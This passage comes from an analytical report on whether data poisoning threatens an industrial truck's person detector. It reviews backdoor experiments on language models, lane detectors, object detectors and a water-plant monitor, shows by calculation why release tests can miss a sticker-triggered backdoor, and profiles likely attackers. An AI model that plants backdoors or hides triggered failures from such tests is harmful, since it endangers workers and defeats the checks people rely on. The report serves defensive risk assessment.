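Critics also object to how much attackers in published papers know. Many attacks calculate their poison from the model itself. Cinà and colleagues describe an availability attack as a search nested inside another search. In simplified form:

max over δ of L(V; θ*), where θ* = argmin over θ of L(D ∪ P(δ); θ)

The attacker makes changes δ to a set of samples P. The victim trains on the clean data D and these poisoned samples, which produces the weights θ*. The attacker wants those weights to give the largest possible error L on clean images V, so they have to work out how each small change to the poisoned samples would affect the result of an entire training run.

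To do this exactly, the attacker needs the victim's training data and model. Cinà and colleagues accept that attackers do not always have this knowledge in practice, but defend the assumption as a way to analyse the worst case. In the 2023 survey, 75.5% of respondents said outsiders could not access their model. An attacker can instead train a substitute model on similar data and hope that the poison also works on the real one, but this makes the attack somewhat less effective. When Shejwalkar and colleagues gave the attacker a substitute with a different architecture, one of their attacks became weaker. They also dismiss an earlier method of this kind as ineffective in federated learning. That method took about ten days to compute poison for part of a set of handwritten digits.

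Partial knowledge is easier to get. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who has the pretrained model but not the data used to fine-tune it. If anyone can buy or download the truck's backbone, any outsider could be in this position, but they would still need a way to get their samples into the maker's data.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examines whether attackers outside research use methods this elaborate. A gradient shows how to change an input or a training sample to raise the model's error fastest, and computing it exactly requires the model's weights. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incidents involving gradients or adversarial examples.

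They then looked at three cases from practice. A cybersecurity company gave them about 9,000 samples, all from a single month, that its phishing detector had been uncertain about. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and in a small subset of the others the researchers found tricks known for decades. At Facebook, they found that spammers have to get past several layers of filters, and that few events reach the layer where deep learning is used most. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-place teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

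Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences. Only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort. They argue that a real attacker picks the cheapest way to reach the goal, so papers that measure only queries or computing time cannot show which attacks are worth carrying out.

All three cases involve evading phishing or spam filters, not poisoning. The researchers are also careful about the claim in their title. They end their conference slides by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

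If attackers prefer simple methods, the truck's maker has less reason to worry about images with calculated noise. But the labeller's helmet-sticker attack is also simple and requires no gradients or queries. Cinà and colleagues note that attacks with a fixed trigger need less computation than optimised ones, though they may be less effective and easier to detect.

### Critiques and replies since 2025

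*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) argues that most threat models for large language models assume an attacker can add or change training data, whereas developers treat their data as valuable and can protect it with access controls and encryption. These measures do not help if someone altered the data before the company collected it, or if the person altering it is authorized to access it.

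Some researchers have responded by assuming a weaker attacker. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) studies models that learn one task after another. The attacker can alter the data for only one task and never sees the trained model. The paper calls this the simplest and most realistic scenario. A supplier who delivers one batch of images for one of the truck's retraining rounds would have similarly narrow access, although the truck's maker, unlike in the paper, retrains on old and new images together.

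*FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing the risk of attacks on machine learning, lists the kinds of access that each attack needs, such as altering training data, setting labels or getting feedback from the model. Several of the poisoning attacks it covers need no inside knowledge of the model but still need access to the training data. The truck's maker would learn more from checking this list against its own training pipeline than from an average over 271 practitioners, mostly in other industries.

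Another criticism is that researchers usually average success rates over randomly chosen targets, which mixes inputs that are easy to poison with inputs that are hard (*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, 2025). An attacker who wants the truck to fail to detect one particular person may succeed less often than the average suggests, because that person may be a hard target, while one who doesn't care which person it is may succeed more often by choosing an easy target.

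The original complaint still applies to some new work. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) leaves for future research whether poisoning remains as effective when the attacker controls only part of the training pipeline, or when the defender checks the data before training. The critics have added little evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, says that no real attacker is known to have used gradients to evade detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and offers no new evidence. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 survey of access.

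### Which version of the critique survives

The critique is strongest against experiments that assume an attacker can alter a large share of the training data. To alter 10% of the truck's images, ten labellers with the same workload would have to work together, or one person would need access to a supplier's or the maker's entire data set. An outsider has no obvious way to do either. A manufacturer can reasonably give low priority to experiments that poison at least 10% of the data, unless one company labels or stores most of its data.

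The objection that attackers are assumed to know too much about the victim's model is sound when the attacker has to calculate the poison from that model. It does not apply to mislabelled images, which require no knowledge of the model, or to a backdoored backbone, which the attacker built.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six attacks they studied are possible in practice and need countermeasures. Their critique does not show that poisoning in general is unrealistic, and they do not claim that it does. Their survey shows that most companies keep outsiders away from their finished data sets, but a maker of safety components also has to consider the people it gives access to. The truck's labeller can already alter 1% of the images. Whether that makes the labeller dangerous depends on how few altered samples can plant a backdoor and whether the release test would find it.

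## What a small number of altered samples can do, and whether release tests find it

Twenty altered images were enough to make lane-detection models misjudge the direction of a road when two traffic cones stood beside it, and 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model with 13 billion weights. The labeller in the warehouse truck example can change 2,000 images, far more than either attack used. Both attacks also altered a far smaller share of the training data than the 10–30% common in research. But altering a small number of samples has worked less reliably on object detectors, the kind of model the truck uses, and the truck's maker has a release test that might expose the attack.

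### How a model learns a backdoor

A much simplified version of the truck's detector shows why a few samples can be enough. Suppose it gives each image a score

s = a·v − b·t

and reports a person when s is above zero. Here v measures how much the image looks like a person, and t is 1 if the helmet sticker is in the picture and 0 if it isn't. Training adjusts the weights a and b. At the start b is zero, so the sticker has no effect.

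After each image, training changes b by η·t·(p − y), where η is a small step size, p is the probability of a person that the detector calculates from s, and y is the label (1 for a person, 0 for no person). An image without the sticker has t = 0, so b doesn't change. If the labeller has deleted the box around someone with the sticker, t is 1 and y is 0, so b grows by η·p.

If a clear view of a person gives a·v = 4 and η is 0.1, the sticker outweighs the person after about 50 such updates. These can come from 50 pictures used once in training or 5 pictures used ten times each. Having 2,000 or 200,000 other pictures makes no difference, because none of them changes b.

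The 50 updates also reduce a, because they train the detector not to count something that looks like a person as one. But thousands of correctly labelled examples of people raise a again, so the trained detector finds people without the sticker about as well as before and misses anyone with it.

Real networks spread what they learn about a sticker over many weights that also serve other purposes, rather than storing it in a separate weight, so further training on clean images can weaken a backdoor. A network may also learn a broader rule than the attacker wanted, such as ignoring anyone with any marking on their helmet, which a release test would be more likely to reveal. If some pictures with the sticker have correct labels, training on them lowers b, so the attacker needs more altered pictures.

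### The 250-document study

The clearest evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They gave larger models more training text, as developers normally do, up to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) for the largest.

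The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each had the opening of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

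The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The same share of the truck's 200,000 images would be a third of one image, so a percentage from one study is of little use for judging another.

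In a second experiment, the researchers resumed training a model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The model didn't switch languages without the trigger or in response to a similar phrase. The backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean text alone.

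Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the truck's case, because its maker fine-tunes a purchased model. The researchers fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion weights to refuse a harmful request unless the trigger followed it. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on how many poisoned samples the attack needed. The added clean data were harmless instructions, which could not contradict the backdoor, just as pictures without the sticker leave b unchanged in the simplified detector. The poisoned models did about as well on standard tests as models fine-tuned without poisoned samples.

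Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted during the main training run survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. They also studied only a few simple behaviours and left open whether complex ones need more samples.

### Why a detector may be harder to poison

A trigger phrase is the same string of characters every time, but a helmet sticker appears larger or smaller depending on its distance from the camera, and it may be tilted, dirty or in shadow. The attack must also suppress all of the detector's overlapping predictions about a person, because the truck will still brake if one remains. Model size may matter as well, since larger models learn from fewer examples, and a detector that runs on a truck probably has far fewer than 600 million weights.

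*BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors directly on object detectors. In one attack, which resembles what the truck's labeller would do, the attacker puts a trigger on some objects in the training images and deletes the boxes around them, so that the detector learns to overlook objects with the trigger. The paper's own attack, BadDet+, also changes the training procedure by adding a penalty to the loss whenever the detector confidently recognises an object with the trigger.

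The table shows the results for three detector designs on a standard collection of everyday photographs. Mean average precision is a common score for detectors that reflects both missed objects and false detections. "Hidden" is the share of objects with the trigger that the attack caused the detector to miss.

| Detector | Precision without attack | Precision after deleting boxes | Hidden by deleting boxes | Precision after BadDet+ | Hidden by BadDet+ |
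|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 39.2 | 37.3 | 35% | 38.0 | 97% |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.0 | 36.6 | 40% | 36.1 | 98% |
| DINO | 50.4 | 38.0 | 97% | 44.4 | 98% |

Deleting boxes hid fewer than half of the objects from two of the detectors. It worked almost every time on DINO, but DINO's score on ordinary images also fell by 12 points, which a maker who could compare it with an earlier version would probably notice. So in this experiment, an attacker who could change only the data got a backdoor that was either unreliable or likely to be noticed. Dunnett and colleagues say that the older attacks still failed in some cases even with a much larger share of the data poisoned.

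The truck's labeller might do better than these figures suggest, because the labeller wants to hide only people, while the attack in the table had to hide objects of every kind. Dunnett and colleagues also mention earlier experiments that used a particular T-shirt as the trigger for hiding people. They have an interest in showing that data poisoning alone is unreliable, because they propose an alternative. That alternative requires control over training, which the labeller lacks and the truck's backbone vendor has only for the backbone.

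Another weakness of published attacks is that researchers usually paste the trigger into training images digitally, and models trained this way often respond poorly to a real, printed trigger. *DETOUR* (2026) tries to overcome this by training with triggers in many positions and sizes, and reports that its backdoor works consistently across locations, scales and fields of view. The labeller wouldn't have this problem, because their trigger is a real sticker, but they would have difficulty getting enough pictures that show it.

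### Traffic cones and lane detectors

The experiments closest to a moving machine concern lane detection, which finds the edges of a vehicle's lane. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) assumed an attacker who works for a company that annotates training images and who knows nothing about the model. This attacker is in the labeller's position but can also edit the images.

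The trigger was two traffic cones, one upright and one on its side, close together in the next lane. Cones look natural on a road, but the researchers found no examples of this arrangement in common traffic data sets. They edited the cones into 20 to 100 of 3,626 training images (0.6–2.8%) and redrew the lane boundary in those images so that it led into the neighbouring lane. They then trained four types of lane detector on the data and measured the angle between the correct and predicted directions of travel, using 50 test images with the cones and 50 without.

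With 20 altered training images, the models' average errors on test images with the cones ranged from 15.8° to 24.6°. Models trained on clean data had errors of 0.8° to 3.1° on the same images. Altering 100 images instead of 20 raised the error only slightly, to between 20.8° and 25.4°. On images without cones, the poisoned models' errors stayed below 3°, close to those of clean models.

The researchers also found a way to poison images whose labels look correct. Developers usually shrink pictures before training, and an attacker can alter a picture so that it looks normal to an inspector at full size but turns into a different picture when shrunk. A correctly labelled picture of a right-hand bend became a picture of a left-hand bend with cones when shrunk, but kept its original label. With 100 such images per model, the errors were between 21° and 35°. Someone who only supplies pictures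 to the truck's maker could try this if they can guess which common shrinking method the maker uses.

Han and colleagues then tried the backdoors on two vehicles, a car built for research on autonomous driving and a small unmanned vehicle, in a car park and on a road. In one run, the small vehicle's model identified a right turn as a left turn, and the vehicle hit roadside trees. The researchers document these runs with pictures and videos but give no success rate, so the runs show that the attack can work on a real vehicle but not how often it does.

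*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) tested a backdoor on 100 photographs of two types of cone, taken by day and by night at four closed road sites. The backdoor worked on 57 of them, a lower rate than in simulation. When the researchers added artificial rain, blur or obstructions, it worked on 45 to 49.

A backdoor's success rate per image is hard to convert into a failure rate for a machine that processes many images a second. Suppose the truck fails to brake only if its detector misses a person in nine consecutive images, as in the robot-arm project by Kurzidem and colleagues. If each image had an independent 57% chance of a miss, the chance of missing all nine would be 0.57⁹, or about 0.6%. But if the backdoor always works in some lighting and never in other lighting, the same 57% rate would mean that the truck fails to brake in 57% of situations.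 The attacker could also test the sticker in advance and choose a place where it works.

### Poisoning through an industrial sensor

The lane experiments required someone to tamper with stored images. In industrial control systems, an attacker may be able to poison a model by falsifying sensor measurements, without altering any stored data. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) studied this for neural networks that monitor a plant for signs of attack. Operators often retrain these networks on recent readings because pumps, valves and processes change over time.

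The monitor predicts each sensor's reading, ŷ, and compares it with the actual reading, y. At each time step k, it takes the largest difference across all sensors, r_k = max |ŷ_k − y_k|. It raises an alarm if r_k stays above a threshold τ for a set number of consecutive readings, so a short spike doesn't trigger one.

Suppose an attacker wants to report a low water level while a tank is overflowing. A sudden false reading would set off an alarm, so the attacker first shifts the reported level toward the false one by an amount too small to trigger the alarm. At the next retraining, the monitor learns this value as normal, and the attacker can shift the level a little further. After enough rounds, the monitor accepts the false level that would have set off an alarm at the start.

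Kravchik and colleagues tested poisoning attacks on recordings from a small water treatment plant built for research in Singapore. They simulated seven attacks that would make a tank overflow or run empty, each against four monitors that looked at different lengths of signal. A simple method that moved the poisoned data step by step towards the false reading succeeded in 25 of the 28 cases and needed between 1 and 39 poisoned sequences of readings. A more elaborate method that calculated gradients succeeded in 20. In most cases the attacker needed more sequences when the monitor looked at longer stretches of signal, and some attacks failed when the researchers lowered the alarm threshold.

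This was a simulation in which the attacker knew the monitor's weights and when it would retrain, and the researchers had no access to the plant. The monitor is also not a certified component. The truck's maker freezes its model between releases, so an attacker couldn't shift it a little every day. A safety function that retrained itself on field readings would be much more exposed.

A release test is more likely to catch this attack than an attack triggered by a sticker. The poisoned monitor raises no alarm during normal operation, which is correct, so a test on normal data would reveal nothing. A test that simulates a false tank level would probably expose the attack. Engineers have a reason to run that test because they already know that an overflowing tank is dangerous, whereas nobody has a comparable reason to test a person detector with one particular sticker.

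### Attacks that weaken under ordinary training

Altering a few training samples appears less effective when the attacker must keep the labels correct and hide the changes in faint noise. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) repeated several such attacks on image classifiers under conditions closer to practice. The attacks succeeded 69% to 92% of the time in setups modelled on the original papers.

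Feature collision, which targets a single photograph, had the highest success rate, at 92%. The rate fell to 51% when the researchers randomly flipped and cropped the training images, which is standard practice, and to 7% when they simply mirrored the targeted photograph. An attack this sensitive would probably fail in a warehouse. Another attack plants a backdoor with a hidden trigger, and its success rate fell from 69% to 18% when the researchers used a more common type of network.

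The researchers then set up a standard test in which attackers could alter 25 of the 2,500 images used for fine-tuning, or 1%, the same share that the truck's labeller controls. The best attack succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker had the victim's pretrained network and the victim left it unchanged. When the victim used a different network, no attack in this test reached 10%. An attacker can buy a copy of a widely sold pretrained network, so if the truck's maker uses one and leaves it unchanged, the 85% figure is more relevant.

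Training a model from scratch offered less protection against Witches' Brew, a newer attack. The attack succeeded in 26% of trials with 500 altered images on one data set and in 32% with 250 on another. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that many published methods pose no practical threat but some recent ones should worry practitioners.

They also found that the percentage of poisoned data is a poor measure of an attacker's strength. When they kept it at 1% and changed the size of the data set, attack success rates changed without a consistent pattern. This agrees with the results on language models, where the percentage was also a poor measure, but it gives no reason to expect that 250 samples would be the right number for images.

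All the attacks in this benchmark use clean-label poisoning, so its results are a reason to worry less about someone who supplies the truck's maker with subtly altered pictures. They have little bearing on the labeller, who can delete boxes and use a visible sticker.

### How far demonstrations have come

*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) proposes four levels for judging how close research on an attack has come to a real vehicle. Kathrin Grosse, who led the surveys of practitioners, is a co-author. The table applies these levels to poisoning and backdoors.

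| Level | What someone has shown | Examples in their review |
|---|---|---|
| I | The attack works on a type of model used in vehicles, but on an unrelated task such as face detection | none listed |
| II | It works on a relevant task, such as recognising traffic signs | traffic signs, laser-based object detection, route planning, traffic control |
| III | It also works in a vehicle or a similar testbed | lane detection |
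| IV | It has affected a vehicle on the road | none known |

The lane-detection example, which they say was tested on a small vehicle, is apparently the work by Han and colleagues. Newer experiments have also reached level III but have not gone beyond it. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) tested a backdoored lane detector on a small robot driving at 1 km/h in a laboratory, and counted the attack as successful if the robot left its lane.

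*MOBA* (2025) extends physical testing to lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. It trained poisoned models on a public data set, then attached triggers to a real vehicle and recorded about 500 samples of it from different angles and distances. This is more realistic than editing a trigger into stored data, but the vehicle carrying the trigger was only the object to be detected. The recordings therefore fall between levels II and III, as do the 100 photographs of cones from 2025. The water-plant simulation belongs at level II, if one applies a scale made for vehicles to it.

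Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that an attack can appear directly at level III or IV before anyone has studied it at a lower level. Level IV attacks may therefore be possible even though that level is empty, but there is no real case from which to estimate how often they happen.

The levels also describe only what a poisoned model does, not how the poison got into the training data. The researchers who poisoned a lane detector prepared the training data themselves, so they didn't have to get a job at a labelling company or slip altered images past a manufacturer's checks. Even a level III experiment therefore leaves out the step that the survey respondents who dismissed poisoning considered hardest.

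### Degraded models and backdoored models

Fernández Llorca and colleagues argue that a poisoned model is unlikely to reach production if the attack damages its general performance, but that a backdoor is easy to overlook. They give no figures for either claim, but the truck's release test can check both.

Suppose a clean version of the detector misses the person in 2% of the 20,000 test images, or 400 images. Chance would move this number by about 20 in either direction. An availability attack that raised the miss rate to 3% would add 200 misses, ten times the usual variation. The maker would notice the increase if it knew that 400 was normal. The faulty malware filter that one survey respondent described showed up in a similar way.

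But the maker may not know how many misses are normal, because it has only a pass mark for its first model and no earlier version to compare it with. If the pass mark allows 600 misses and a clean model would have had 400, an attacker can add almost 200 and the model will still pass. Even with an earlier version, the maker could overlook a decline that happened in small steps over several rounds of retraining.

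Damage that affects only one group is also harder to notice. If 200 of the test images show people crouching and the poisoned model fails to detect all of them, the overall miss rate rises by at most one percentage point. The problem becomes obvious only if the maker counts crouching people separately. So the claim about degraded models is reasonable for crude attacks, provided the maker has a good reference and breaks its results down by situation.

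The evidence that backdoored models behave normally without the trigger is more mixed than Fernández Llorca and colleagues suggest. The poisoned lane detectors and language models did behave almost normally, but the DINO detector lost 12 points. An attacker who cannot see the maker's network or its test results cannot tell in advance which outcome to expect.

### What 20,000 test images can show

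To see how much a test could reveal about a backdoor that leaves ordinary performance intact, assume the best result possible. The detector makes no mistakes on 20,000 independent images. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰⁰

The chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/20,000. The maker can therefore say with 95% confidence that the detector fails on fewer than about one in 6,700 images, as long as those images are like the ones in the test.

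Now suppose that the sticker appears in one of every 100,000 such images. The chance that the test includes it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

so in about four out of five tests, nobody would see how the detector responds to it. The maker would need about 300,000 test images for a 95% chance of including the sticker once. In a more realistic test with 400 ordinary misses, a single extra one would hardly attract attention anyway.

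The confidence limit doesn't rule out a backdoor either. Let q be the share of images with the sticker, s the failure rate when it is there and r the failure rate when it isn't. The overall failure rate is then

q·s + (1 − q)·r

If q = 1/100,000 and the backdoor always works (s = 1), the sticker adds 0.00001 to the failure rate. This is one fifteenth of the 0.00015 limit, so the backdoored detector could pass the release test without a single error.

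For accidental faults, a low q is reassuring, because a situation that is rare in the test images should also be rare in the warehouse. But an attacker can give someone a helmet with the sticker. Whenever that person walks in front of the truck, q is close to 1 and the failure rate is s, regardless of the release test result.

The 20,000 images may also be worth fewer than 20,000 independent ones, because pictures taken a fraction of a second apart in the same aisle show nearly the same thing. If they came from 2,000 scenes with ten such pictures each, the test would be worth about 2,000 independent images, and the limit would rise from 0.015% to 0.15%.

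A release test can also miss the tampering if the person who altered the training labels labelled the test images too. Suppose the maker has one pool of 220,000 labelled images and sets aside 20,000 at random for the release test. If 50 images in the pool show the sticker, four or five of them will probably end up in the test, and the chance that none does is below 1%. But if the labeller deleted the boxes in all 50 before the split, the test labels are wrong in the same way as the training labels, and the test counts a detector as correct when it ignores the people with the sticker. The maker can avoid this by having other people photograph and label the test images at another site, but those images are then unlikely to show the sticker.

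## Who would poison an industrial safety component, how and why

The people who can most easily alter the warehouse truck's training data have little to gain from hurting a pedestrian, and the attackers who have sabotaged industrial plants mostly targeted the machinery itself. The truck's maker has to think about the exceptions in both groups.

The table shows what seven kinds of attacker could reach. It adds two invented assumptions to the truck example: the two labelling suppliers share the work equally, and 20,000 of the 200,000 training images come from 500 trucks already in service.

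| Attacker | Access path | What they could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Employee of the truck's maker | Works on the data, the training or the release | All 200,000 images and their labels, and perhaps the test images and the weights |
| Labelling supplier's staff | Draws the boxes | Labels on 2,000 images (1%) |
| Data or model supplier | Runs a labelling company, or delivers the backbone | Labels on 100,000 images (50%), or the backbone's weights but none of the maker's images |
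| Outside criminal | Breaks in, for example with a stolen password | Nothing at first, then whatever the stolen account can edit |
| Competitor | Bribes an employee or supplier, or hires a criminal | Whatever that person can alter |
| State | Any of these routes, or several at once | Potentially all the data, the weights and the truck's software |
| User | Sends pictures back from trucks in service | 40 images per truck (0.02%), but not their labels |

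An attacker who can alter many images may still not control what the model learns from them. Suppose the labeller wants 50 pictures that show the helmet sticker, and an accomplice wears it in the warehouse while the maker is recording. If the suppliers hand out images at random, the labeller gets 1% of the pictures with the sticker, so it would have to appear in about 5,000. Other labellers would correctly draw boxes around the accomplice in the remaining 4,950, and the detector would learn to recognise people with the sticker. The attack becomes practical only if one labeller gets all the pictures from a recording, or if the labeller can use something that already appears almost exclusively in their batch, such as the jackets worn at one customer's site.

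### Employees and labellers

Employees sometimes sabotage their employers. In 2025, a US court sentenced a software developer to four years in prison for planting code that locked out thousands of colleagues when the company disabled his account. In Australia in 2000, a man took over a council's sewage pumps by radio and released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage after the council refused him a job. He had been a supervisor at the company that installed the radio-controlled system.

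Both men used the tools of their trade. A labeller with a grievance would presumably falsify labels, as the workers in one account given to Grosse and colleagues may have done. But someone who just wants to spoil the work doesn't need a trigger, and careless or random labels are the kind of damage a release test is most likely to catch. A labeller who wants to injure a particular person has many quicker ways to do it than poisoning data and waiting for the next version of a truck.

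An engineer at the truck's maker who has a grievance is one of the few attackers for whom poisoning could be the better method. They could instead change the braking software, or raise the score that the detector needs before it reports a person. But the release test would probably expose a raised threshold, and the software's version history would show who had made the change. Deleting 50 boxes from the labels of 200,000 images would leave no such record if the maker doesn't log label edits. The engineer may also know what the release test covers. Even so, the 2025 case shows that angry developers may tamper with code instead.

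### Suppliers

The owners of a labelling company or a backbone vendor depend on their reputation with many customers, so they would risk a lot by poisoning one customer's model. They have a stronger motive to save money and hide it. Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleaner only during the test. A labelling supplier could carefully label the pictures it expects the maker to check and rush the rest. This would be fraud, but it falls outside the definition of poisoning because the supplier doesn't want to change how the model behaves.

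Someone who works for the backbone vendor, or who has broken into its network, may have other motives. They could try to train the backbone so that any part of an image containing a certain pattern produces the same features as empty floor. If the truck's maker left the backbone unchanged, its detector might overlook a person wearing that pattern. Other products built on the backbone could have the same weakness. The attacker wouldn't need to know that the truck exists, but without knowing, they couldn't test the backdoor on it and would have no particular reason to want the truck to hit someone.

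### Criminals and competitors

Most criminals who break into companies want money. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a review by the security company Kaspersky of about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most involved phishing, ransomware and backdoors (in the ordinary sense of hidden ways into a computer), and only a handful reached the machinery.

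Ransomware lets a criminal demand payment as soon as the maker's files are locked. A criminal who poisons a detector can't earn anything from it until it's in service, and even then has to persuade someone to pay. The criminal could instead claim to have poisoned the data without doing so. If an intruder had been able to edit the training data for a week, the maker would have to compare every image and label with a trusted copy before it could dismiss the claim. *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, describes a similar problem with production records. It argues that restoring a server does not prove that the goods made while the records were unreliable meet their specifications.

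A competitor would gain most from a visible failure, such as a late release or a recall. Lowering the detector's overall accuracy would serve that purpose better than a hidden backdoor. Even if the release test caught the problem, the product would still be late. But the competitor would need an accomplice, who could later expose it. It could do similar damage legally by buying one of the trucks, finding situations in which the truck fails to detect people, and publishing the results.

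### States

A state can solve problems that a lone labeller could not. It could recruit several labellers, place someone in the warehouse on the day of the recording, and later send someone with the right sticker to the target site. It would also have time to wait. A warehouse truck is an unlikely target, but the same detector might end up in a port or an ammunition factory.

States that attack infrastructure often want to choose when the damage happens. In 2022, the Russian group Sandworm tripped circuit breakers in Ukrainian substations to coincide with missile strikes, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A poisoned detector would be hard to fit into such a plan. The truck's maker retrains only twice a year, so up to six months could pass before altered images affected a model, and that model would still have to pass its release test. Once the backdoor was in service, the attacker could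 choose when to trigger it, but only at sites where someone could put the trigger in front of a camera.

### Users who want a faster truck

The truck's users have the most ordinary motive. A truck that brakes too often delays their work, so they may want it to brake less often without wanting anyone hurt. German accident insurers estimated in 2006 that people had bypassed more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines at least some of the time.

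A single user can poison only a few images, but a customer with 50 trucks would supply 2,000 of the training images, as many as the labeller handles. The customer could only influence which pictures the trucks took, not their labels. It would be far quicker than poisoning the data to lower the truck's sensitivity, if the settings allow it, or to cover the camera, if the truck still runs with it covered.

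This changes if the maker lets users label the data. Suppose the truck had a button for reporting a false alarm, and the maker trained the next model on those reports. Drivers in a hurry might press it every time the truck stopped for someone standing at the edge of an aisle, and the next model would learn to ignore such people. This would be poisoning if the drivers meant to make the truck brake less, but accidental corruption if they pressed the button out of habit. Poisoning the data this way would require no technical knowledge. The release test would catch the change only if it included people at the edges of aisles.

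### The case for attacking the machine directly

A labeller, who can edit only bounding boxes, and a backbone vendor can reach every truck only through data or weights. They are exceptions to the strongest objection to taking poisoning seriously, which is that anyone able to enter the training pipeline could do harm more directly. The objection does hold for an intruder who controls the maker's whole network and for a user standing beside the truck.

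Attackers who can choose between poisoning and direct sabotage need a reason to prefer poisoning. One possible reason is delay, since an employee could leave the company months before the poisoned model went into service. But the 2025 case shows that ordinary code can also be written to act on a later signal, and its author can choose that signal more precisely than someone who depends on a retraining schedule.

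Deniability is a stronger argument. A labeller who leaves out 50 boxes may just seem careless. Carelessness would be hard to believe if an investigator found after an accident that every missing box belonged to someone with the same sticker, but the investigator would first have to suspect the sticker. A state needs this cover less because it can hide behind a front. Help Net Security reports that the company that investigated sabotage at an Israeli food producer blamed a persona directed by the Iranian state.

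Poisoning also reaches every unit sold, but so does a malicious software update. In 2020, SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, discovered that intruders had hidden code in an update that about 18,000 customers could have installed. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. An intruder at the truck's maker could try to hide code in the braking software in the same way, and the attack wouldn't depend on what a neural network learned.

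Poisoning's main advantage over altered software is that it stays hard to find even when someone is looking for it. An attacker spent about two years gaining the trust of the project behind XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, and then added a backdoor. In 2024, an engineer noticed that logins on his computer were taking about half a second too long, and he traced the delay to the malicious code by examining the program. But someone who suspects the truck's detector has only a file of numbers to examine, and can't tell from them which sticker to test.

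This advantage matters most to an attacker who wants lasting access to many machines and can tolerate failure, and matters little to one who wants to damage a single plant soon.

### What capable attackers chose

The closest precedent for an attack on a certified safety function is the Triton malware. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached its Triconex safety controllers, which are designed to shut the process down if it becomes dangerous. They installed the malware, which could rewrite the controllers' programs while the plant was running. A physical key on the controllers could have blocked the changes, but staff had left it in the position that allowed them.

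The attack failed when the malware caused an error that made the controllers shut down the plant, and the investigation exposed the intruders. In 2022, the US Justice Department announced charges against an employee of a Russian state research institute. The intruders got into a safety system certified to SIL 3, two levels above the camera sensor that Invanta announced. They attacked it when it was already running in the plant.

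Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at the Iranian uranium-enrichment plant in Natanz. *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (Capra, Forbes and colleagues, 2026) explains that isolation was for decades a primary way of securing industrial systems. Stuxnet got past that isolation on USB drives, then changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings, so for a long time the breakdowns could be mistaken for equipment faults. The attackers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, were able to delay Iran's enrichment work and deny responsibility without poisoning any data.

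Neither plant had a trained model to poison, so neither case shows that attackers considered poisoning and rejected it. Triton suggests a reason an attacker might prefer poisoning. The controllers detected a fault in their programs, but a backdoored detector runs exactly the program its maker released, so it would pass an integrity check.

An older piece of malware, fast16, comes closer to poisoning. Researchers at SentinelLabs uncovered it recently, and its core components date from 2005. As Help Net Security explains, it corrupts the results of engineering simulations rather than touching machinery, and engineers saw no sign of a problem. One of its mechanisms works only in simulations of explosion and compression above 30 g/cm³, a density that uranium or weapons-grade plutonium reaches when compressed before an implosion.

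The attacker behind fast16 chose to corrupt the information that engineers relied on, but only under conditions that mattered to the target. A backdoor in a model works the same way. So at least one very capable attacker has valued hidden, selective errors enough to build a tool for them. But fast16 altered software on the victim's own computers, and its author had to understand nuclear weapon design. Help Net Security says this category of attacker barely exists.

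Most attackers lack that kind of knowledge, though the intruder at the Israeli food producer had some. They forced valves open and flooded the refrigeration compressors with liquid carbon dioxide, which destroyed them. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, destroyed itself because of an error in its targeting check, and its author had never finished the function meant to raise chlorine levels. Kaspersky's researchers called many recent attempts "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

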